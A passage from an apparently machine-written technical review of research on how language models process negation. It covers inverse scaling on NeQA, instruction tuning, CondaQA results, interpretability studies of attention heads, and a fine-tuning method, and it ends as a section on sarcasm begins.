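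Polarity prediction gives the better evidence on whether examples or objectives matter more, because it uses unaltered Wikipedia sentences. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned to predict words in Wikipedia. RoBERTa Base still gained 7.9 points on CondaQA from this task, so it apparently learned something from the text that it had not learned from word prediction. However, the proportion of negated sentences also changed, from about 9% of Wikipedia sentences in Hossain and colleagues' count to half of the target sentences.

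Polarity reversal adds new examples as well as a new objective, and the balance of those examples matters. RoBERTa Base scored 49.8% on CondaQA when Rezaei and Blanco used only examples with an added negation, 49.5% when they used only examples with a removed negation, and 57.3% when they used both. This could be because, if every false continuation has an added "not", the model can solve the task by looking for that word, much as entailment models learned to treat it as a sign of contradiction.

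Changing the objective probably did more than adding negated sentences in both studies, but neither ran a control that continued ordinary word prediction on the same Wikipedia sentences, half of them negated, for the same number of steps. If that training raised CondaQA scores as much as polarity prediction did, the proportion of negation in the text would be the better explanation.

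## Negation as models grow and are tuned to follow instructions

BERT and RoBERTa have at most about 355 million parameters. Most later language models are much larger and train on far more text, but in 2022 and 2023 several groups found that scores on negated questions could fall as models grew. If models mishandled negation only because their training data contained too few examples of it, scores should have risen steadily.

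### Below chance on NeQA

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the 11 winners, out of 99 entries, was NeQA, a set of 300 two-choice questions. Its creators took common-sense questions that contained "is" and added "not", which swaps the right and wrong answers. For example, "A beagle is not a type of ___?" offers the choices "dog" and "pigeon".

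Crowd workers agreed with the intended answers 98% of the time. Small models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. Once pretraining took more than roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, many model families scored below 50%, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models in the contest.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the fall to a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. A small model can't answer even the question without "not". A larger one has learned that a beagle is a dog, so it picks "dog" and gets the negated question wrong. On this account, scores should recover once a model can also use the "not".

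In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for this recovery in Google's PaLM. The largest version of PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of NeQA questions PaLM answered correctly at each size.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
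| Question only | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| With one worked example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| With the same example, reasoned step by step | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Given only the question, the largest model did better than the 62-billion-parameter one but still worse than guessing. With PaLM, performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks was U-shaped, falling and then rising as models grew, while performance on four others kept falling.

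In the last row, adding the reasoning to the worked example (chain-of-thought prompting) more than doubled the score of the 62-billion-parameter model without any new training. As with the rare ciphers, this doesn't rule out rarity as the cause, because reasoning may make up for a lack of examples. The scoring also changed. The models in the last row wrote out an answer, while in the other rows Wei and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two choices.

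### Separating knowledge from negation

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, who include NeQA's creators, explain the U-shape by splitting the task in two. Let a be the model's accuracy on the plain questions, and let n be the probability that it switches its answer when the question is negated. If these are independent, the score on the negated questions is

score = an + (1 − a)(1 − n)

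The term *an* covers cases in which the model answers the plain question correctly and switches its answer when the question is negated. The other term covers cases in which the model is right by luck. For example, it may mistake a beagle for a pigeon, ignore the "not" and pick "pigeon".

Suppose n is 0.2. If a model's accuracy on plain questions rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its score on negated ones falls from 0.44 to 0.26. With n at 0.9 and a at 0.9, the score is 0.82. The formula can also be written as

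score − ½ = 2(a − ½)(n − ½)

Extra knowledge lowers the score when n is below one half and raises it when n is above one half, so a model's score can fall even though its handling of negation hasn't changed.

To check the idea, Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-3, including a series that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They measured a directly. For n, they asked the models to tell negated questions from plain ones, and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The predicted scores below come from putting their measurements into the formula.

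| Model | Plain questions (a) | Telling negated from plain | n | Predicted NeQA score | Actual NeQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | about 0 | 53% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 0 | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 0.02 | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 0.90 | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 0.98 | 93% | 71% |

The formula predicts the direction correctly, which is all that Zhang and colleagues claim for it, but it misses the last three scores by 17 to 29 points. With 100 questions, chance explains at most about 10 points of each miss. The rest is probably due to how n was measured. Davinci-v2 could nearly always tell that a question was negated, yet it answered only 56% of the negated questions correctly. Solving the formula for n gives 0.57 for this model, well below the 0.90 from the detection test, so detecting a negation is evidently easier than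 using it to answer.

Prompts also made a large difference on NeQA. Worked examples without reasoning lowered davinci's score from 31% to 9%, while examples with reasoning raised it to 89%. Davinci-v2 and davinci-v3 reached 98% with reasoning, so NeQA leaves almost no room for today's reasoning models to improve.

Zhang and colleagues built a larger NeQA of 1,718 questions but drew their 100 questions from subsets where larger models clearly did better on the versions without negation. This makes the fall in accuracy on negated questions steeper than it would be for NeQA as a whole. In two subsets they left out, GPT-3's accuracy rose little with size on plain questions and fell little on negated ones, as the formula predicts.

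Some of the questions are also odd. The choices for "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" are "baku" and "kidnapped", and a model trained to predict text can be expected to avoid "kidnapped" because it is an unlikely continuation. But the same mistake occurs on a question whose negation was not added by rule. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an exam question that begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Small models gave high confidence to the answer that would be right without "doesn't", and the least confidence to the correct answer.

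### Rarity can produce the same curve

Under the formula, a shortage of useful negation examples could also cause inverse scaling. A model may learn ordinary facts long before it learns what "not" does to them, and its score on negated questions will fall in the meantime. This weakens the argument that inverse scaling indicates a shortcut, which assumes that more text and more parameters would relieve a shortage of examples.

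Zhang and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They added a sentence to each of a set of film reviews from SST-2. Most reviews got "This does suggest it is good" or "This does suggest it is bad", depending on their label. A small share got "does not suggest" instead, with "good" and "bad" swapped. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes to predict the words of these texts, and tested whether the models could complete both kinds of sentence.

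| Share of reviews with "not" | After one pass through the data | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Larger models do worse | U-shaped |
| 0.1% | U-shaped | Larger models do better |
| 1% | Larger models do better | not described |

SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, so 0.01% is around 7 negated reviews and 1% is around 670. Accuracy on the sentences without "not" rose with model size in every case. Because the share of negation changed while the task stayed the same, the experiment is direct evidence that rarity can cause inverse scaling.

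It is less clear that rarity had this effect in GPT-3. Roughly 13% of the sentences in BERT's pretraining text contained a negation, over a thousand times the lowest share in this experiment. But every "not" in the experiment reverses the next word to be predicted, and few do in ordinary text. Nobody has counted how often such cases occur in a real corpus, but if they make up only one sentence in ten thousand, the experiment may be a fair model of pretraining.

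The experiment also qualifies the complaint that predicting words is a poor way to learn negation. GPT-2 learned it from word prediction alone, given several hundred examples in which the next word depended on the word "not".

### "Few"

"Few" also reverses what a sentence implies, and it is much rarer than "not". In *Rarely a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) give two reasons why it might be hard for language models. Sentences with "few" are uncommon, and their other words are usually ones that often occur together without "few", such as "children", "like" and "toys" in "Few children like toys".

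Michaelov and Bergen tested 22 models on 960 sentences from two experiments on human language processing. All the models did poorly with "few", and the larger ones generally did worse. Both of the reasons they give could be at work. As with NeQA, comparing model sizes doesn't separate them, because a larger model associates children with toys more strongly whether or not it has learned anything about "few".

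In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023), Akshat Gupta disputes the result, which he attributes to an inappropriate testing method. Using other measures, he found that models were better at distinguishing "few" from "most". The result for "few" is therefore weaker evidence for inverse scaling than NeQA.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without it on six negation benchmarks. Most of the models had at most 6.7 billion parameters, but they also tested GPT-3 (175 billion), its instruction-tuned version InstructGPT, and the instruction-tuned Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion).

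One benchmark has sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of words that would make it false. Truong and colleagues measured what share of the probability of a model's top answers went to the listed words. That share was always below 15% but rose with model size, and they conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation. That doesn't follow, since a small model may avoid "painkiller" only because it hasn't learned what ibuprofen is.

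Changing the prompt was more informative. Errors rose sharply when Truong and colleagues put the affirmative sentence before the negated one. Errors rose further when they also hid the drug's name, so that the prompt read, in effect, "Something is a type of medicine. It isn't a type of ___". With no drug named, the models can't have been recalling a fact about it. They were apparently repeating a word from the prompt, much as BERT answered "talk" after "Talk? Birds can ___".

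Truong and colleagues also tested models on the 4,500 entailment pairs to which Hossain and colleagues had added "not". Models without instruction tuning generally did no better than guessing, and their size made almost no difference. Only the newest instruction-tuned models did better than chance. One of these, Flan-T5-XXL, is far smaller than GPT-3, so the tuning evidently mattered more than the number of parameters.

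But tuning may have taught these models how to answer entailment questions in general, with or without negation. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work in which large untuned models did little better than guessing on ordinary entailment pairs too. Tuning also didn't reliably eliminate inverse scaling. In the NeQA results of McKenzie and colleagues, the Anthropic models that scored below chance include a series tuned on human preferences. The researchers didn't use the dialogue format those models were trained on, which may have lowered their scores.

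### CondaQA and newer scores

NeQA's questions are short and artificial, but CondaQA, which Abhilasha Ravichander and others published in 2022, uses real passages. Tan and Blanco list earlier results beside their own from September 2026. A model is again consistent only if it answers correctly for all four versions of a passage.

| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
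| text-davinci-002 (the davinci-v2 above) | Prompt only | 54.0 | 16.3 |
| RoBERTa Large | Fine-tuning | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| UnifiedQA-v2 Large, 770 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 66.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters (2026 test) | Prompt only | 58.9 | 14.8 |
| RoBERTa Large with extra training on prefixes and suffixes (2026 test) | Fine-tuning | 68.0 | 33.4 |

Text-davinci-002 got more than half of its individual answers right but seldom answered all four versions correctly. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on about a million question-answer pairs, did better on both measures.

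On NeQA, Tan and Blanco report 38% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 63% for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 71% for davinci-v3 in 2023. None of these scores involves step-by-step reasoning, and the Llama models tested in 2026 are small, so the scores don't show how well a current commercial model can do when it reasons first.

### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

English can often express the same negation with "not" or with a prefix. "Not" is far more common than any one prefixed word, so if performance depended on the frequency of the cue, models should do better with "not".

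In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found the opposite in most of the 29 models they tested on short inferences about what is possible, probable or certain. In a typical prompt, they state that Savir must be at the party, then ask, "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is "no". In a matching prompt, "not correct" replaces "incorrect", and other pairs use "invalid" and "not valid". Each model answered 2,400 such pairs.

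Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The prefix was easier for 25 of the 29 models, including most of the strongest.

| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | Answered "yes", prefix | Answered "yes", "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 91.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
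| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 77.6 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (the smallest) | 67.9 | 57.0 | 5.6 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 54.7 | 59.1 | 31.1 | 17.1 |

Sonnet's 17.5% is far below what guessing would produce, so it must usually have answered as if the "not" were absent. The smallest Gemma 4 does better with "not" than the larger ones, but only because it nearly always answers "no", which is correct for most of the negated questions. Hasan and colleagues found that most of the 29 models lean heavily towards "yes" or "no" even when nothing is negated.

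Hasan and colleagues point out that the low scores with "not" may not show a failure to understand negation. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?" can be a request for agreement, and a person who thinks he will come might well say "yes". A model that ignored the "not" would also say "yes", so we can't tell from the answer how the model read the question. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. If questions of this form are usually answered "yes" in the pretraining text, the test involves a concept shift, because the benchmark counts a different answer to the same words as correct.

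Neither account fits all the results. "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" can also be a request for agreement, and a model could ignore its "not" just as easily. Yet average accuracy was 56.5% on questions of this form, about the same as with "incorrect", and 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?" Hasan and colleagues conclude that certain constructions, rather than the word "not" itself, cause the difficulty.

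How a model splits text into tokens may also matter. A common word such as "incorrect" may be a single token, so the model can learn its meaning directly, as it would for "wrong", whereas it has to work out "not correct" from two tokens. This would explain why average accuracy was similar for "Is it incorrect that…?" (56.0%) and "Is it false that…?" (58.4%), which has no prefix.

Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in NeQA. Inverse scaling was clear when they added a separate "not", but not when they changed "able" to "unable" or "can" to "cannot". They suspect this is because those changes replace a word instead of adding one. But they had only 50 questions for each type of negation, and neither study checked how the models' tokenizers split these words.

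Tan and Blanco claim in the title of their September 2026 paper that "affixal negations yield better negation understanding". The claim is about which examples are best for training. They further trained five models to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article contains a negation, as Rezaei and Blanco had done. In separate runs, they trained each model on about 558,000 examples of each kind of cue: affixes, single words such as "not", and phrases such as "no longer". The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on CondaQA after this training. In the control, the models learned to predict whether one sentence follows another, using pairs in which the second sentence has no negation.

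| Model | No extra training | Affixes | Single words | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 46.8 | 50.1 | 48.3 | 46.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 54.1 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 48.6 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 58.9 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 51.8 |

Affixes gave the best result for all four. Tan and Blanco thought the greater variety of affixed words might be responsible, so they repeated the training with six cues of each kind and the same number of examples for each cue. Affixes still beat single words, by 0.3 to 4.0 points.

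The paper describes the control as harmful, which was true for three of the four models. But the control raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 9.8 points, while affixes raised it by 13.9. Most of the gain from affixes, the largest in the table, may therefore have little to do with negation.

Training on affixes raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 14.2 points on questions about affixes and by 13.5 on questions about single-word cues. It even helped more with single-word cues than training on those cues did. If the problem were too few examples of each cue, the gains should have been concentrated on the cues used in training.

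Before the extra training, RoBERTa and the larger Llama both scored lower on questions about affixes than on those about single words (51.3% against 57.2% for RoBERTa, and 56.4% against 60.5% for Llama). This counts against any general advantage for words like "unable", although CondaQA's questions differ from cue to cue, and the ones about affixes may be harder.

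## What current models compute when they read "not"

A score on negated questions doesn't show why a model fails. The model may be unable to use "not", or it may be able to use it but have another part of its computation outweigh the effect. In the first case, training on more examples of negation could supply the missing ability. In the second, a developer would have to strengthen the existing ability or weaken whatever competes with it. Researchers examine the model's internal computation to tell these cases apart.

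These models are Transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each word, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention module, made up of units called heads, which copies information from earlier words. Each layer also has an MLP, a small network that works on one word's numbers at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final word's numbers into a raw score for every possible next word.

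### A response too small to change the answer

Zhou and colleagues phrased each of 162 question pairs in four ways, giving 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" should end with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" should end with "dog". They tested six open models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. None was instruction-tuned, so gaps in fine-tuning data can't explain the models' errors.

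A model gets a prompt right if it gives the correct word a higher raw score than the other word. If D is the raw score of "dog" minus the raw score of "frog", the model gets the negated prompt right when D is above zero. Sensitivity is a weaker test that measures the percentage of pairs in which D is higher after the negated prompt than after the plain one.

Suppose a model gives "frog" a score of 8 and "dog" a score of 2 after the plain prompt, then 7 and 5 after the negated one. D rises from −6 to −2, so the model is sensitive to the negation, but it still answers "frog". The last column below gives accuracy on the negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers.

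| Model | Plain accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Llama preferred the plain answer on 95.2% of plain prompts. If it had ignored the "not" and kept the same preferences on the negated prompts, it would have scored 4.8% on them. It scored 50.5%, so the change of wording reversed its preference in at least 45.7% of the pairs, even though accuracy near 50% looks like guessing.

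This is evidence against an older conjecture. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) suggested that large models treat "not" as a grammatical error, because negation words are rare in training text, and process the sentence as if it were positive. Counts of negation in ordinary English had already made it doubtful that these words are rare, and the six models clearly don't discard "not".

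High sensitivity is still only weak evidence that a model can use negation. The plain prompts contain "indeed", which may itself raise the score of "frog", so part of the difference may not come from "not". A model that merely became less certain after "not" would also count as sensitive, because its scores for the two words would move closer together. Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's computation and, as a result, its answer.

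Zhou and colleagues switched off attention by restricting the final word of the prompt to information from itself and from the start-of-text marker, which carries no content. The change is fairly mild because the final word already gives those two positions 64% to 80% of its attention on average. They applied it from a chosen layer onward. Starting at layer 17 of 32 worked best for Llama and raised accuracy on negated prompts by 17.3 points without any training. By that layer, accuracy on prompts without negation was already close to its normal level.

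The late attention was therefore pushing some answers towards "frog" when earlier layers favoured "dog". Zhou and colleagues call this a shortcut because the heads seem to promote words that often occur with "amphibian", regardless of the rest of the prompt. They chose the best layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the gains, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Llama still got 32% of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut explains only part of the problem.

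They also tested OLMo 2 at various points in its pretraining. Its accuracy on negated inputs fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. PaLM's scores on NeQA followed a similar U shape as the model grew, and the cause may be the same, but OLMo 2's size stayed fixed and only the amount of training changed.

The rarity of negation in training text could cause the early fall, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on film reviews with very few negations. Rarity explains the levelling off less well. If too few examples were the only problem, more text should have kept helping, but OLMo 2 finished at 54.0%.

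### Building "not an amphibian"

A model could get to "dog" in two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression and construction. In suppression, it promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of frogs and newts. In construction, it first combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new concept, something like "mammal or reptile", and then promotes words that fit it.

They traced the computation in Llama 3.1 and Mistral and found signs of both. In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By about layer 4, a simple classifier could detect negation in the prompt almost perfectly from the numbers at that position. In Llama, attention around layer 14 then carries the result to the final word. Switching off that attention sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while switching off attention around layer 17 raised it.

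Zhou and colleagues converted the output of the middle layers directly into scores for words to see what those layers contribute. After "not gas", the output promoted "solid", and after "not in Asia" it promoted "America". Another language model labelled the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers and found at least one related to the negated concept in over 80% of examples. Among the words whose scores fell most, it found one related to the original concept in just over 30% of examples.

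These percentages exaggerate construction's lead over suppression. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so an annotator with 90 words to choose from is more likely to find a match for the negated phrase. The evidence from later layers is also limited. The researchers inspected 20 examples by hand for individual features that promote suitable words, and found interpretable ones in only eight. One of these features promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source.

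### Suppressing "Madrid" and promoting "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues used open questions, so a model had to find its own alternative. They took questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This gave them 105,048 examples, and they kept half for testing.

All eight models often repeated an answer they had first got right. When they did change it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Larger models did better in Gemma 3, the only family tested at several sizes. The model with 4 billion parameters changed its answer in 39% of cases, the one with 12 billion in 47% and the one with 27 billion in 63%.

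(GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the eight, also judged whether answers had changed, including its own. On a sample of Gemma's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 98% of the time.)

Most of their internal analysis concerns the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and begins with questions on which negation worked. They ran the model on a negated question, replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the plain question, and measured how far its preference moved back towards the old answer. Information about "not" reached the final word mostly through words such as "the capital of", while the direct route from "not" had little effect.

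The information about negation that reached the final word was much the same for every question. Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation caused in the model's activations at that word, then subtracted this average from the activations on negated questions. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, so the account is best supported for Gemma.

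A signal that is the same for Spain and Japan can't specify which city to name. Three later changes produce the alternative:

- Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads take more information from "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- Some units in the MLPs promote particular cities, such as "Paris".

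Within a category, a model promotes much the same answers whatever answer it is supposed to avoid. If its usual alternative for capitals is "Paris", it can switch to "Paris" when the negated question is about Spain, but when the question is about France, "Paris" is the answer it should avoid. Consistent with this, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answers less often when the original answer was also their most frequent answer to negated questions.

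When the model wrongly repeats its original answer to a negated question, the same changes occur but are weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model avoided the original answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. Yoon and colleagues then took 606 questions on which the model always repeated its answer and doubled the change that negation caused in 256 MLP units. This reduced the repetition rate from 100% to 58.6%. On the questions where the model stopped repeating its answer, negation had already changed the units in the right direction, but not by enough. The remaining failures could have another cause, or could need a larger change in these units.

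### Where the two accounts differ

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to late attention heads that counteract a sound negation mechanism. Yoon and colleagues find the weakness in the mechanism itself, which lowers the original answer too little and promotes a favoured one whether or not the question rules it out. They also disagree about how a model reaches its answer: in the first account it mainly uses a representation of "not an amphibian", while in the second it suppresses "Madrid" and outputs a familiar city.

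The prompts may explain much of this. "Not a gas" suggests natural opposites, solid and liquid, which a model can learn as concepts, while "not the capital of Spain" covers every city except one, which is hardly a concept. The models also differed. Zhou and colleagues used pretrained models, and Yoon and colleagues traced instruction-tuned ones.

The two groups may also be describing some of the same heads. A head that retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" helps with the plain question but hurts with the negated one, so one researcher could call it a shortcut and another insufficiently suppressed. But five such heads are not enough to explain the failures, since the model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time after Yoon and colleagues removed what those heads took from words such as "Spain". The obvious way to settle this would be to run both sets of interventions on the same prompts and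 models.

Work on instructions such as "do not mention the Eiffel Tower" also points to competing processes. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 29.7% of them made the forbidden word less likely and 26.7% made it more likely. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest promoting heads were around layers 12 to 17. This resembles the order in Llama, where attention that helps with negation comes shortly before attention that hurts.

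Mann and colleagues call the result a rebound, by analogy with people who think of a white bear because someone told them not to. However, they compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text, and any mention of a word might make it more likely for a while. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes a more useful comparison, between forbidden concepts and concepts that the prompt simply mentioned. A forbidden concept was harder to recover from the models' internal numbers than a mentioned one, but much easier than an absent one. The instruction thus partly worked, but it did not remove the concept.

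Findings about individual attention heads may not carry over to other text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced negation in GPT-2 Small to a few heads in layers 4 to 6. By the paper's measure, disabling these heads weakened the model's response to negation on the paper's own template sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside dataset.

### Finding the "not" and what it applies to

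To use a negation, a model has to recognise the cue and its scope, the part of the sentence that the cue affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the cue is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both abilities in GPT-J, from 2021, and the newer Qwen3-4B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, without instructions, and then a sentence from a collection of reviews. The baseline answer is always "not" for the cue and everything from the cue onwards for the scope, or the last word of the sentence when only one word of the scope is required.

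| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Mark each token 1 (in scope) or 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Neither model found the cue more often than a program that always answers "not". The scores for scope depend heavily on the form of the answer. Qwen copied the whole scope correctly 76.0% of the time but gave the scope's last word correctly only 32.6% of the time, although anyone who has found the scope can read off its last word. Some of the errors must come from having to work out the task from examples, and the zeros in the last row are weak evidence about how the models handle negation.

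Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for a compact internal representation of each task. They averaged the output of ten important attention heads over prompts with worked examples, then added the average to the model's activations when it received a sentence without examples. They also tried a related method that replaces the activations at the end of the prompt. These methods could restore about 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen's on finding cues, but only between 0% and 50% on scope.

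This is consistent with the finding that Gemma has a general signal for negation but adapts poorly to what the question excludes. The connection is loose, though, because copying several words is harder to trigger than copying one, whether or not the words involve negation.

### A correction that grows with confidence

If a model already moves in the right direction, a developer can train it to move further. Yoon and colleagues designed a training method, ALiT, that asks for a larger correction when the model was more confident of its original answer. It first computes the raw scores z for the opening token of the answer to the plain question and to the negated one. It then extends the difference between them:

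target = z(plain) + β × [z(negated) − z(plain)]

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. ALiT searches for the smallest β between 1 and 20 at which some other answer outscores the original answer by as much as the original outscored the runner-up on the question without the negation.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4 on the plain question, and they score 7 and 6 on the negated one. "Paris" must end up ahead by a margin of 6. Negation lowered "Madrid" by 3 and raised "Paris" by 2, so each unit of β shifts the gap by 5 points in favour of "Paris". A β of 2.4 gives "Madrid" 2.8 and "Paris" 8.8, which meets the margin. If "Madrid" had started at 13 and fallen by the same amount, the margin would be 9 and β would have to be 3.6. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the target and penalises changes to its answers on plain questions.

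The researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on questions from PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions. On new PopQA questions, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table gives results for the other five benchmarks, which are outside the fine-tuning distribution. Variety is the percentage of answers outside the most common category.

| Training | Answers changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety |
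|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Penalty on the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning on alternative answers | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Penalising the original answer, much as Hosseini and colleagues had done with BERT, didn't teach the model what to say instead, and over two fifths of its new answers were of the wrong kind. Fine-tuning on alternatives made the answers repetitive. On PopQA, their variety fell to 8%, with the model giving the same alternative to almost every question in a category. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

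The size of ALiT's gain is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate breakdown by Yoon and colleagues, the trained model changed 67.1% of its answers when the original differed from its usual alternative and 40.2% when the two were the same. No weighted average of those figures can reach 85%, but the breakdown may cover a different selection of questions.

All four methods had a large effect with about 15,000 negated questions, a tiny fraction of the number of negated sentences in any pretraining corpus. The success of ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the models had seen too few questions of this type. ALiT's success also suggests that the model already responded to negation in a non-random way, because ALiT derives its targets from that response and uses no list of acceptable answers. If the response had been absent or random, extending it would not have led to other cities.

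### Confident answers to an unusual question

In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was higher, although the strength of this link varied between models. Stronger retrieval of "Madrid" by the heads does not appear to explain the link, because Yoon and colleagues did not find that the heads they had identified supported the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. The confidence must come from elsewhere in the model or correlate with some other property of the question.

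One such property could be fame. If models are most confident about well-known capitals, this result fits the earlier prediction that they should make more negation mistakes about those capitals. But the researchers did not sort their questions by how often the facts appear in the training text.

This link is a problem for the detector that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which flags answers given with low confidence. The answers that most need a flag tend to be the ones the model strongly supported before the negation was added. Negation usually weakens the original answer. In the frog example, considering only the two words, it lowers the probability of "frog" from 99.8% to 88%. Comparing the two figures would reveal the drop, but the detector would run only on the negated question. It probably wouldn't flag an answer at 88%, since models answer many ordinary questions with less confidence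 than that.

High confidence doesn't show that a question is familiar, either. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange thing to ask, and a reader might take "not" for a misprint of "now", in which case "Madrid" is the helpful answer. Yoon and colleagues deliberately kept such questions, including "What is by no means the capital of India?" They used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove candidates with bad grammar, ambiguity or a changed meaning, about 17% of the total, but told it not to reject questions for being unnatural.

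The results of Hendrycks and colleagues show that models often stay confident on unfamiliar inputs. A confident "Madrid" therefore doesn't count against the idea that the question is an outlier in the pretraining data or a new kind of input.

The oddness of the questions probably inflates the failure rates, as it did in BERT's completions about robins, but it explains the internal results less well. If Gemma had processed "not" as a misprint, its retrieval of "Madrid" should not have weakened, yet it did, even when Gemma went on to answer "Madrid". Testing models on negated questions that people do ask, such as "Which of these cities is not a capital?", and comparing the results with human answers would give a fairer estimate of the failure rate.

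## Sarcasm: rare, and dependent on who is speaking

Unlike negation, sarcasm has no particular words that mark it. In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) trained a simple classifier on Reddit comments. It learned to treat "obviously", "totally" and "so fun" as signs of sarcasm, but people use these sincerely too.

### The same words, sincere or sarcastic

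*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked people to explain sarcastic tweets they had written. One tweet began "Thank @user for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings! You did not disappoint!" The writer signing books had berated the tweeter in front of a large audience for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore. A fan who enjoyed the signing could have posted the same two sentences sincerely.

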